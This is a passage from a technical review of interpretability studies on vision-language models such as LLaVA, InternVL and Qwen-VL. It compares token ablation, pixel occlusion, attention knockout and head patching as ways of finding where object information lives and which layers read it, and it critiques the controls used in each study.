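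Removing a second ring of tokens hardly lowers classification accuracy further. With 21% of the tokens gone, about one answer in ten still names the object. Some information about the object may have spread to the remaining tokens, but guessing is at least as likely an explanation, given how often the models listed objects that weren't there. Box coordinates are much harder to guess, and localization falls almost to zero.

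The most surprising result is that the 7B model still gets 55.3% of classifications right when only the object's interior tokens are replaced and its outer ring is spared. This fits Schaumlöffel and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the whole set of ablations, that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. But it doesn't mean that the interior tokens lack information. The spared ring holds most of the object's tokens, roughly 29 out of 46 on average, and any of them may duplicate what the interior contains. The test also removes nothing from small objects. An object two tokens wide has no interior, so its result is the same as the baseline. The average therefore understates the effect on objects that do have an interior. Replacing only the ring would be a useful comparison.

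### A baseline that should be 100%

If the filter keeps only objects that all three models identified, each model should score 100% on classification before any ablation. Instead, the baselines are 58.1% and 65.3% for the two LLaVA models and 83.3% for InternVL-3.5.

The most likely explanation is that the filter used a different question or scoring rule from the main test, but Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't specify what it used. It probably wasn't the yes/no question. If the false-positive rates cover the full set of 6,403 objects, the model that wrongly answered "yes" 70% of the time could have passed at most 30% of them, or about 1,920, and the final set is larger than that.

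An object that passed some other test may still appear in the model's list when its pixels are gone. The 19.4% that survive ablation in the 7B model are therefore an upper limit on the answers that depend on evidence about the object in other tokens. Comparing them with answers to the same list question on the inpainted copies would remove most of the doubt.

The same procedure on Pascal VOC, an older photograph collection, gave baselines of 73.4%, 83.0% and 97.1%. Replacing the object tokens lowered these to 31.4%, 54.8% and 52.9%. The 13B model kept two-thirds of its correct classifications on Pascal VOC, but less than half on COCO. Guessing from the list may be easier on Pascal VOC, which has 20 categories to COCO's 80. Random ablations of the same size had almost no effect on either collection.

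### Shuffling the tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also kept all the visual tokens but changed their order, to find out whether the arrangement matters.

| Accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization, original order | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Localization, object tokens shuffled among themselves | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Localization, all tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
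| Classification, original order | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Classification, object tokens shuffled among themselves | 58.4% | 65.2% | 83.2% |
| Classification, all tokens shuffled | 62.4% | 67.0% | 81.2% |

Classification hardly changes when all the image's tokens are shuffled, so each token must carry enough information about what it represents regardless of its position in the sequence. Predicting a bounding box does depend on position, but in LLaVA, rearranging the tokens within an object makes almost no difference. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this "containerization", meaning that the tokens jointly mark out a region whose internal order is irrelevant. They describe the loss from shuffling within the object as slight, which is true of LLaVA but not of InternVL-3.5, where localization falls by almost half. InternVL's merged tokens and separate image views may contribute to this drop.

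A related test copied random tokens from inside the object into the ring around it. The models' boxes grew by about the same amount. For example, a face with an eye token below the mouth still got a larger box.

This limits how the encoder spreads information. If the tokens around a dog normally resembled dog tokens closely enough, the predicted boxes would probably be too large already. The neighbouring tokens probably hold evidence for the dog in a weaker or different form, which can help the model name it without marking their positions as part of the dog.

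### The same ablations on video

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took questions about everyday actions from STAR, a video benchmark, and kept those that the model answered correctly on the original video but not with the crucial object masked. This filter does give a baseline of 100%. They replaced the object's tokens with an ImageNet average in two families of LLaVA models, each with a version trained on images and one trained on video. The table shows the percentage of answers that remained correct, for open questions and then for yes/no questions.

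| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-NeXT, image | LLaVA-NeXT, video | LLaVA-OneVision, image | LLaVA-OneVision, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (354 on average) | 18.1 / 45.9 | 17.3 / 62.3 | 40.5 / 67.9 | 60.8 / 78.8 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (476) | 10.0 / 34.5 | 12.5 / 49.3 | 33.6 / 53.3 | 52.6 / 67.1 |
| 900 random tokens | 89.4 / 98.0 | 89.3 / 98.4 | 85.3 / 97.2 | 90.4 / 97.1 |

As in the image experiments, masking the object harms accuracy more than ablating its tokens. The models answer every retained question incorrectly when the object is masked, but still answer between 17% and 79% correctly when its tokens are ablated. Yes/no answers survive ablation more often than open ones in all four models, as they did in LLaVA-1.5.

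These numbers don't establish how far information spreads, though. Zhang and colleagues count a patch as part of the object only if it lies wholly inside the object's box, so the adjacent tokens may include the object's edges. If the object also appears in frames without a box, its tokens there stay intact. And in the image version of LLaVA-OneVision, about 15% of open answers fail after almost any ablation, whether it replaces 13 register tokens, 100 random tokens or 900. Those answers are probably unstable for reasons unrelated to the tokens' content.

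Zhang and colleagues also put the embedding of the object's name, such as "towel", at all of the object's positions. Accuracy on open questions rose from 17.3% to 82.9%, so the model can still answer with hundreds of foreign vectors in its input. This weakens the objection that hundreds of average tokens might simply disrupt the language model. It is less surprising that this particular vector helps, because the object's name is the answer when a question asks which object someone used.

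### Spatial relations

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested whether answers about the spatial relation between two objects also depend on the objects' own tokens. They used 614 photographs from What's Up, a benchmark of simple scenes in which one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Each question asks where a target object is relative to a reference object. The researchers outlined both objects, replaced the tokens of one at a time with an ImageNet average, and asked the model to give both objects' bounding boxes and choose their relation from four options.

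In Qwen2.5-VL, the two kinds of answer came apart.

| Tokens replaced in Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Share of image tokens | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation | Relation after random ablation of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% | – |
| Target | 4.2% | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Target and one ring more | 6.7% | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| Reference | 6.5% | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
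| Reference and one ring more | 10.2% | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% | 95.1% |

Replacing the target's tokens eliminates most of the boxes for the target but lowers the relation score by only 1.3 points, about as much as replacing random tokens. Also replacing the extra ring of tokens has a clearer effect, especially when the ring is around the target.

The LLaVA-1.5 models add little evidence. The 7B version gets 24.8% of relations right before any ablation, which is about chance with four options, so it shows no spatial reasoning that ablation could disrupt. The 13B version's accuracy drops from 40.2% to 39.4% without the reference object's tokens.

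Liu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-VL judges relations from a coarse layout and doesn't need precise boundaries. That is plausible, but it leaves open which tokens hold the layout information. They ablated the target and the reference separately, so the tokens of the intact object or the background might hold enough information about the ablated one for the model to judge the relation.

There is good evidence that background tokens carry information about an object's position. In Cui and colleagues' work on rows of objects, swapping the tokens of coloured squares reliably switched the answer only if the strips of background above and below were swapped too. They also trained linear probes to read an object's place in the row from its own visual tokens. When they applied the same probes to the background, the predictions formed strips in line with the objects. In a network like this,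 ablating every token over an object can leave information about its position in the background tokens.

They then tested the idea on photographs from COCO by adding the probes' directions to all the visual tokens. This corrected 54.5% of the errors that a small Qwen2-VL model made about left, right, above and below, compared with 13.1% for random directions. They chose how strongly to apply the directions separately for each image, which inflates both figures, but the gap between them suggests that the directions carry spatial information in ordinary scenes.

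Qwen2.5-VL's resilience may also come from the replacement itself, because a block of identical average tokens can reveal where the object was. If the question asks where the cup is relative to the chair, and the only region that stands out is to the left of the chair, the model might answer "left" based on that region's position. The random control doesn't test for this because it scatters the replacements over the image. A better control would add a second block of average tokens on the other side of the reference object and check whether the answer changes.

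The replaced positions can also regain information about the object inside the language model, where they can attend to earlier visual tokens. Combining the ablation with attention knockout would test this. Liu and colleagues ran the two separately, and their knockout only stopped positions after the image from attending to the object's positions. Later visual tokens could still attend to those positions and pass their content on.

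## Do the effects agree when the same places are removed as pixels and as tokens?

A direct test would remove the same grid positions from the same image, first as pixels and then as tokens, and check whether the same answers change. The object studies by Neo and colleagues and by Schaumlöffel and colleagues didn't do this, because they used occlusion only to choose their images. The closest test is a small side experiment on hallucinated objects in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, the conference version of the EAZY study. Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) zeroed the same positions at three stages of LLaVA-1.5 and got almost the same result each time. How much this proves depends partly on how they chose the positions.

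### How EAZY finds the tokens behind a false object

EAZY rests on the observation that a hallucinated object often has a visual trigger. In one photograph of a fruit stand, LLaVA-1.5 reported apples and oranges that weren't there and missed the kiwis that were. While writing "apple", the model attended to patches of papaya and kiwi. Zeroing just three tokens over the papaya removed both false fruits from the description, and the kiwis appeared in it. The method automates this:

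1. The model describes the photograph, and a standard language tool picks out the words for objects.
2. For each object word, EAZY looks up how strongly the word attends to each of the 576 visual tokens in layer 15 of the language model, averaged over the attention heads. It notes the $K$ tokens with the highest scores, with $K = 5$ for LLaVA-1.5.
3. It sets all of these tokens to zero, for all the objects at once, and the model describes the photograph again.
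4. It labels every object that has vanished from the description as hallucinated.
5. It returns to the intact tokens, zeroes only the top tokens of the objects it has just labelled, and the model writes the final description.

On average, this zeroes 9 of the 576 tokens.

To build Hall-COCO, Che and colleagues had GPT-4o screen LLaVA's descriptions for false objects, which human annotators then confirmed. The 200 photographs contain 333 real objects, and the descriptions include 284 hallucinated ones, according to the supplement to *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*. Zeroing the top five tokens of each false object improved the descriptions of 86% of the images and removed 74% of the false objects, though the 74% seems to cover only 240 of the 284. Zeroing eight tokens per object removed about 80% of false objects and about 10% of real ones. Used as a detector, EAZY correctly classified 79% of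 objects as real or false, compared with 63% for the better of two rival methods.

Real objects may survive simply because they have more tokens. An object that covers 40 patches still has 32 after EAZY zeroes eight, whereas a false object may depend on only a handful. Consistent with this, EAZY wrongly removed a small ball and a microwave at the edge of a picture. The tokenizer had split "microwave" into three pieces, and each piece added its own top tokens to the list to be zeroed.

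### Zeroing the same positions at three stages

For the comparison of stages, Che and colleagues used 500 COCO photographs and measured hallucination with CHAIR, which checks the objects in a description against those in the picture. The sentence-level score is the share of descriptions with at least one false object. The other score is the share of all mentioned objects that are false. (The supplement prints the two formulas under each other's labels.)

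| Where the chosen positions become zero | Descriptions with a false object | Mentioned objects that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 49.6% | 14.4% |
| Image patches | 39.0% | 11.4% |
| Encoder output | 40.4% | 11.8% |
| Language model's input | 38.8% | 11.4% |

Converted to counts, the first column is 248, 195, 202 and 194 out of 500 descriptions, so zeroing the patches and zeroing the tokens differ by only one description. Che and colleagues infer that the error comes from the image itself and has little to do with the encoder or the projector.

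Compared with the untouched model, zeroing patches leaves 53 fewer descriptions with a false object, and zeroing tokens leaves 54 fewer. We can't tell from these totals whether the two interventions changed nearly the same descriptions or entirely different ones. They are also net figures, because an intervention can introduce false objects as well as remove them. Counting the descriptions that both interventions fixed, that only one fixed, and that each made worse would show how much the two effects overlap, and it needs no new model runs.

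There is also no run with randomly chosen positions, which matters because false objects seem to be fragile. When Che and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to whole photographs from Hall-COCO, new false objects soon replaced most of the original ones. If zeroing any nine patches disturbs a description enough to remove a weakly supported object, all three stages would score about the same wherever the evidence was. Scores on the two general benchmarks that they report hardly changed under EAZY, so the disturbance can't be severe, but a mild one might be enough to remove such an object.

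The match would be more impressive if random positions had little effect, because the selection favours tokens. EAZY starts from positions that the language model attends to, and step 4 keeps only objects that vanished when it zeroed their tokens. In the contribution matrix, it picks rows with large totals, and the patch run then tests whether the same-numbered columns are large too. If the encoder had moved the papaya's evidence to distant positions, zeroing the patches under the chosen tokens would have done little. So if random positions do have little effect, the result would suggest that the evidence for false objects stays fairly close to the patches that trigger it.

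The three kinds of zero aren't equivalent either. A zeroed pixel is black, or mid-grey if it is zeroed after the image processor adjusts the colours. The projector turns a zero vector at the encoder's output into a fixed nonzero vector, because its layers add constants. Only zeroing at the last stage gives the language model actual zeros. These differences could explain the slightly worse score at the encoder's output, but so could chance.

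### Did the error start in the image or in the encoder?

Suppose covering the papaya removes "apple" from the description. This shows that the papaya triggered the error, but the encoder may still have made it by turning papaya pixels into vectors that resemble an apple's. Covering those pixels also removes any mistake the encoder makes about the papaya, because the encoder no longer receives them. The three-stage comparison therefore can't rule out an encoder error, even if the same descriptions changed at every stage.

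The fruit stand example suggests that the error arises before the model writes the word. When Che and colleagues applied the logit lens to the three papaya tokens, it returned "apple" and "orange". The tokens had already passed through some of the language model's layers, so either the encoder or the language model could have misread the fruit. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) implicates the encoder. It studied how much models rely on objects that merely tend to appear alongside the one in question, and found the same kind of bias in the vision encoder's embeddings alone. A more direct test for the papaya would be to train a probe on the encoder's outputs to distinguish papayas from apples. If the probe succeeded, the encoder would have preserved the difference, and the error would probably come from a later stage.

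Che and colleagues also estimate that visual bias causes 80% of hallucinations, but their reasoning here is weaker. They added heavy noise to the photographs and found that 20% of the false objects remained in the descriptions. They attribute the 80% that vanished to misleading visual evidence. EAZY failed to remove 43% of the remaining objects, or 8.6% of the total, and they attribute those to the language model's expectations. But noise also makes the descriptions shorter, as they point out, and shorter descriptions mention fewer false objects, whatever causes them. The language model's expectations also usually depend on what it recognises in the image. If a model adds a fork to every dinner table, heavy noise can stop it from recognising the table, so the fork disappears and is counted as visual bias.

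### Dropping three quarters of the image

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues removed far more of the image. They used 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph, and the right answer to 149 of them is "yes". They dropped visual tokens at random after the encoder and projector. With 75% of the tokens gone, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3 points of accuracy. A larger Qwen3-VL model and Gemma 3 didn't decline steadily, and both scored slightly above their baselines with a quarter of the tokens missing.

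They caution in a footnote that the encoder may already have mixed information across patches, so content from the dropped positions could survive in the remaining tokens. They respond that later experiments on the pixels gave qualitatively similar results, though the numbers support this only loosely.

| Removed from the image | Points lost, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Points lost, Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
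| 75% of the visual tokens, at random | about 3 | about 3 |
| Top half of the pixels, painted black | 7 | 8 |
| Top half and bottom-left quarter, painted black | 18 | 18 |
| All pixels, painted black | 44 | 45 |

Accuracy on an all-black image is 50%, about chance, so removing parts of the image can lower accuracy by at most 44 or 45 points. Blacking out three quarters of the pixels lowers it about six times as much as dropping three quarters of the tokens. The models remain well above chance in both cases, which is presumably the similarity Lan and colleagues mean.

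Mixing in the encoder could produce this gap, but so could the choice of places. According to the supplement to *Seeing without Looking*, the black area is always the same solid block, while the dropped tokens are scattered. A solid block can hide a whole object, which scattered gaps rarely do. If 432 of the 576 tokens are dropped at random, an object covering 13 patches keeps about three on average and has about a 2% chance of losing all 13. Even an encoder that did no mixing would therefore usually pass on some evidence of the object. Many of the dropped tokens also had little to contribute, since Fan and colleagues classed about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens as sink or dead.

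A matched test would black out the same 432 scattered patches before the encoder. If accuracy again fell by about 3 points, the scattering would explain most of the gap. If it fell much further, the tokens that survive ablation probably carry a lot of information from the removed patches. Neither result would be fully conclusive, because hundreds of small black squares are an unusual input for CLIP.

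Overall accuracy also combines errors on objects that are present with errors on objects that are absent. In a version of the test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, LLaVA-1.5 with three quarters of the picture black missed 39% of the objects that were in the photograph, but wrongly reported only 5% of those that weren't. Averaging over both kinds of question makes the damage look roughly half as large. The 3 points for dropped tokens are also an average over both kinds, so the model could have missed around 6% more of the objects that were present.

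Lan and colleagues looked for a possible explanation for the small losses by examining the encoder layer by layer. They divided the grid into 16 blocks and measured how similar the vectors of different blocks were. The blocks were most distinct around layer 7, and by layer 23 they were nearly indistinguishable by this measure. This is consistent with mixing but doesn't prove it, since a large shared component also makes vectors similar.

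### Hiding only the object

Lan and colleagues then hid the object each question asked about, using only photographs that contained it. One program located the object and another traced its outline. The researchers then painted the object black, painted its whole bounding box black, or had an image editor replace it with an unrelated object. The correct answer after a replacement is "no", but after blacking out it is unclear, because the object might still be behind the black area.

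The table shows how often three models answered "yes". The bottom row comes from the version of the test with an "unknown" option.

| Picture | What remains | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | everything | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Object black | outline, surroundings, scene | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| Box black | size and place of the box, scene | 71% | 84% | 59% |
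| Object swapped | surroundings, scene, a wrong object | 63% | 34% | 50% |
| All black | the question alone | 0% | 0% | 36% |

Removing the object changes the model's preference for "yes" more than it changes the answers. Lan and colleagues also measured the margin between "yes" and "no" for one model, which they don't name. The mean margin was 4.56 on the original pictures, 2.20 with the object black, 1.14 with the box black, 1.05 after a swap and −0.14 on a black image. A margin of 4.56 means odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes", and 2.20 means about 9 to 1. Painting the object black removes half of the difference in mean margin between the original and the black image, yet most answers stay the same. The swap figure is the least reliable of these because it covers all 149 photographs with a present object, but only 117 swapped pictures passed a manual check.

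The effect also depends on the questions. On MME, a broader benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers fell from 74% to 48% when the object was blacked out and to 20% when the box was. When Lan and colleagues instead asked a model to list the most likely objects, the median rank of the object's name as the next word fell from 85th to 458th after a swap. They take the low starting rank as a sign that the model encodes the object weakly. But they ranked candidates for the first word only, so the low rank may only mean that the list starts with some other object.

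LLaVA-1.5 still answers "yes" 87% of the time when the encoder never receives the object's own pixels. A "yes" after the object tokens are ablated is therefore evidence of copying only if the model answers "no" when the pixels are covered.

### Context, outline and prior

A "yes" can survive without the object for at least three reasons, and they call for different controls.

Scene context has the most direct evidence. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest things that often accompany an object, ranked real photographs by how clearly a detector found each of those things, and compared a model's answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of photographs with unusual settings such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in streets without one as in unrelated pictures. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini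 recognised 88.0% of objects when their strongest companion was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Choosing each object's strongest companion after seeing the results inflates this gap somewhat, but the gap also exceeded a random baseline.

They also report that models often claim to see an object after its visual tokens have been dropped. They treat these answers as hallucinations, which is right only if the tokens are dropped before the encoder's first attention layer. If they are dropped later, the remaining tokens may still carry information about the object, so "yes" could be a correct answer.

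The outline matters because a black shape with a trunk and four legs still looks like an elephant. Painting the whole box black removes the outline and lowers LLaVA-1.5's "yes" rate by another 16 points. But the box also covers the ground at the elephant's feet, so the 16-point drop combines the effects of losing the outline and losing nearby context. To separate the two effects, one could cover the object with a black blob of equal area but a different shape, or paste the elephant-shaped hole into an unrelated scene.

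The all-black picture isolates the language prior, the model's tendency to answer "yes" based on the words of the question alone. In the version with an "unknown" option, this tendency is zero for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, and neither model ever chose "unknown". Gemma 3 still answered "yes" to 36% of the questions about present objects. So for the first two models, the wording alone isn't enough to produce a "yes". It could still matter when combined with a picture, because the model has learned to associate kitchens with refrigerators, and a visible kitchen can trigger that association. This makes context and prior hard to separate.

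Context can't easily explain all of the "yes" answers that remain after a swap. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" about only 4% of absent objects in unaltered photographs, compared with 63% after a swap, when the object is also absent. The scenes may explain part of the difference, since an object's real surroundings suggest it more strongly than a photograph suggests a randomly chosen absent object. Traces of the original object may also remain. Asking the same questions about unedited photographs of matching scenes without the object would show how much is due to context.

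Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, answers "yes" 94% of the time when the object is painted black but only 34% when something else replaces it. Most of its "yes" answers for blackened objects thus seem to depend on the black shape, either because the outline reveals the object or because the model treats the paint as covering it. An occlusion map made with black squares would understate the object's importance for this model, and swapping in a different object would give a better estimate.

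### Comparing whole maps

No published study appears to compare complete pixel and token maps for the same images and questions, but two papers come close. The first, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), presents token-ablation maps for LLaVA models beside maps of attention weights. Most of the important tokens lie on the main object, but some lie in the background. The paper suggests that either the encoder stores global information there or the language model uses these tokens as anchors for storing information. If a pixel map of the same photographs showed that covering those background patches had no effect, the tokens' importance couldn't come from what the patches show.

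*Where To Look?* (2026) correlates the causal score of each token inside the vision encoder with the overlap between that token's patch and the object's bounding box. It treats a high correlation as a sign that the model uses the relevant region. A low correlation could mean that the model relies on the scene instead of the object, or that it relies on the object through tokens outside the box. Covering the object's pixels would distinguish these two cases, because the answer should get much worse only in the second.

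The missing comparison would take little compute at a coarse scale. Dividing LLaVA-1.5's grid into blocks of 4 × 4 patches gives 36 blocks, so making both maps would take 73 runs of the language model per question, including one on the intact image. Using the same fixed answer and the same margin for both maps, one could check how often the same block ranks highest in both, and whether the maps disagree more for objects in cluttered scenes or for questions about position.

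## At which layers does the language model read the visual tokens?

Interventions on the visual tokens can show at which layer the language model used part of an image and which positions carried that part's content to the answer, because researchers can intervene only in certain layers or hide a token only from certain positions. An occlusion score can't show either, because covering part of an image changes everything the model computes afterwards.

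### Ablation, late removal and knockout

Ablation at the language model's input replaces a visual token before the first layer, so no position reads the original. Late removal deletes the token after a chosen layer $L$, so positions after it in the sequence keep what they read from it up to that layer. Attention knockout keeps the token but stops chosen positions from reading it in chosen layers, so its content stays available to other positions and in other layers.

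| Intervention on one visual token | Where its content can survive |
|---|---|
| Ablation at the input | in tokens that received the same content in the vision encoder |
| Removal after layer $L$ | also in any later position that read the token in layers 1 to $L$ |
| Knockout for the last position, all layers | also in every position between the token and the last one |
| Knockout for all text after the image, all layers | in the encoder's copies and in later visual tokens |
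| Knockout for all later positions, all layers | only in the encoder's copies, as with dropping the token |

Suppose the model reads information from a dog's visual tokens into the position of the word "dog" in the question at layer 12. Deleting those tokens after layer 15 does no harm, because the word's position already holds what the answer needs. A token map made at layer 15 would therefore be blank over the dog, even though the answer depended on those tokens. Blocking access to them in layers 1 to 15 would also do no harm if the model could still read them at layer 20. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* similarly warns that knockout measures the damage from cutting a path, which doesn't establish that the model normally uses it.

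### What the last position reads for itself

Neo and colleagues applied knockout to LLaVA-1.5 on their 100 open questions. They stopped the last position, which produces the answer word, from reading chosen visual tokens, either in a window of about ten layers or in all layers. The table gives the share of performance that remained after knockout and after ablation of the same tokens at the input.

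| Visual tokens | Knockout, layers 15–24 | Knockout, all layers | Ablation at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Everything except the object and adjacent tokens | 0.96 | 0.82 | – |

The ablation percentages for these questions are all multiples of 1/90, so the model probably answered 90 of the 100 correctly before ablation. If so, the gap between 0.82 and 0.80 is one or two answers, and the gap between 0.67 and 0.13 is about 48. Average tokens in the input might disturb the model and explain some of the larger gap, but replacing 250 random tokens broke only 17% of answers. Most of those 48 answers must therefore have survived knockout because some other position read the object and passed its content on.

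Neo and colleagues conclude that the model moves object information directly from the object's tokens to the last position in the middle to late layers. Their figures support this only as a minority route. Earlier work had suggested that the model summarises the image in the bottom row of visual tokens, so they stopped that row from reading the rest of the image, and performance stayed at 1.00. The bottom row is therefore unnecessary for these questions, but the test doesn't cover indirect routes through the other visual tokens that come after the object or through the words of the question.

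Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, compare the direct route from the image to the current position with indirect routes through earlier text positions. They gave models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked for a reply beginning "The fruit in the image is". While the model wrote the fruit's name, they hid the whole image either from the current position alone or from every position after the image.

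| Fruit named correctly | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Current position blocked | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| All positions after the image blocked | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |

In both 7B models, blocking the detours lowers the score by another 18 points. The 3B model shows no sign of using them. The smallest model does worse when only one position is cut off from the image, apparently because it then names things from the puzzle ("the fruit in the image is money") or denies that there is a fruit. The scores in the bottom row stay above zero because models guess common fruits, and the Qwen models sometimes correct themselves a few words later.

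Timing mattered as much as the route. Hiding the image while the models wrote their introductory words didn't lower accuracy in any of the four.

### Which text positions receive the image?

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied the order of these transfers in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used six types of question from GQA, a dataset about everyday photographs, and analysed each model only on questions it answered correctly. For each of the 40 layers in LLaVA-1.5 13B, they blocked one route in a nine-layer window around that layer and recorded the relative change in the answer's probability.

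Stopping the question from reading the image had the largest effect, cutting the answer's probability by about 60% on average in roughly the first five layers. A second drop of about 21% appeared near layer 10 for four of the six kinds of question, with smaller drops for the other two. Stopping the last position from reading the question lowered the probability by up to 30% in the middle layers. Stopping that position from reading the image directly made little difference, except for a slight effect on questions like "In which part of the image is the dog?"

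They then divided the image into the objects that the question mentions and the rest of the image. Blocking the rest produced most of the early drop, and blocking the objects produced most of the later one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that information from the whole image moves into the question tokens first, followed by information about the relevant objects, and that the result then moves to the last position. When they applied the logit lens to the last position, the answer appeared around the middle layers, first in lower case and later with a capital letter.

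The early drop is the less certain of the two. Blocking every image token at once removes most of what a question word can attend to, and the softmax shifts that weight to the remaining tokens. The drop could come from this shift as well as from the lost image content. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* avoids the problem by replacing the keys and values at image positions with averages instead of blocking attention to them. Measured this way, early heads in LLaVA models attend heavily to the image but contribute little to the answer. Repeating the GQA experiment with average keys and values would show how much of the 60% remains.

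The two studies also disagree about which text tokens receive image information. In *Interpreting Attention Heads*, models had to answer "What is the main object in the image? Please answer with a single word." The image information went to the final colon and to pieces of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the reply, and almost none reached the words of the question. With only the most important attention heads switched on, allowing just those positions to read the image preserved 97.7% of the answer's score in LLaVA-1.5 7B.

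Both studies used LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, so their results probably conflict because the tasks differ. Many of the GQA questions include the possible answers ("wood or metal?") or the objects to look for, so the model can match words in the question against the image. "What is the main object in the image?" doesn't include any such words. The same difference may explain why Neo and colleagues, who avoided naming the answer in their questions, found a larger direct effect on the last position. However, they also blocked all layers at once, while Zhang and colleagues' main results come from blocking windows of nine layers.

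Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, to "describe the image". When they blocked the generated words from reading the image in every layer, the model still described the main things in it, so the instruction's positions held a rough description of the image even though its wording contains no clue about any picture. A second language model compared the objects in the model's new description with those in its original one, and the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and invented objects, was 0.4. Even when knockout changes almost nothing, the score only reaches about 0.8, because it is ambiguous what counts as the same object. The text positions alone therefore gave about half of the achievable score, mostly for prominent objects. The model left out a bagel, a smartphone and a tube of toothpaste.

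The apparent contradiction with *Interpreting Attention Heads* may arise because the two papers group tokens differently. Kaduri and colleagues divide the sequence into image, query and generated tokens, so their query group includes both the instruction and the markers before the reply. Their result doesn't show which of those positions held the description.

They also tried the reverse, hiding the image from the query but leaving it visible to the generated words. F1 fell to zero, which they take as proof that the query holds a compressed image that the model needs. But the outputs in their examples were apologies and statements that the model had no access to visual content or couldn't describe images, which suggests a narrower explanation. If processing the query without the image leads the model to treat the image as missing, it will refuse even if the generated words could have drawn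 on the image. Starting the reply with "The image shows" would test whether they could.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the text positions and the image tokens hold different information. Kaduri and colleagues kept the states from the "describe the image" run and used them to answer new yes-or-no questions from MME. Accuracy was 61.0% with only the query's states, 62.4% with only the 2% of image tokens that received the most attention, and 77.2% with both. The ordinary model scored 84.8%.

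### Which layers and heads do the reading?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention from every position after the image to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In the LLaVA-1.5 models, blocking the early to middle layers did the most damage, both for listing objects and for giving a bounding box. In InternVL-3.5, blocking the middle to later layers did the most damage. Blocking a single layer hardly affected the listing task, so the models seem to extract an object's identity over several layers.

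To find the attention heads responsible, they ran their repair test on 50 images. They copied one head's output at the prompt positions from the run with the object (the source) into the run without it (the base) and measured the perplexity of the correct answer. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of every token, and it rises as the answer becomes less likely. The mediation fraction is

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}}$$

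If the perplexity is 4 without the object, 1.5 with it and 3 after the copy, the copy has removed 1 of the 2.5 points of difference, so the head's fraction is 0.4. A negative value means the copy made the correct answer less likely, which happened often in InternVL.

Most of the heads with a clear effect were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. The images and the intervention were the same, so the difference seems to come from the models. LLaVA's range also fits a separate finding that linear probes recovered a visual token's grid position best at around layers 12 and 13 of the LLaVA language models. Those layers are close to where knockout did the most harm to bounding boxes.

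Neo and colleagues found their largest effect somewhat later, in layers 15 to 24, but they blocked only the last position. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all the text after the image, so their effect also includes earlier transfers to other words. If image information reaches those words first, as Zhang and colleagues found, the two results are consistent.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the heads for naming and for locating objects as largely distinct. The top ten heads for each task have two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, however, the top 50 for each task have 20 in common, while two random sets of 50 from its 1,024 heads would share between two and three on average. They also claim that the model identifies an object before locating it, because switching off the naming heads also ruins the bounding boxes. But many of those heads are locating heads too.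 Switching off only the naming heads that aren't also locating heads would be a fairer test.

They also conclude that a handful of heads carries nearly the whole effect. In *Interpreting Attention Heads*, by contrast, removing one head's access to the image barely mattered. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. The researchers therefore removed many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model

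$$\hat\pi(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

where $x$ records which heads are intact, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted answer score and $\theta$ gives each head's contribution. Restoring 80% of the score took far fewer heads than it took to push the score below 20% by removal. So a few heads are enough to carry the image content, and others take over when those few are missing. Copying a head into a run without the object reveals the first fact, and removing one head at a time runs into the second.

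### Deleting the whole image partway through

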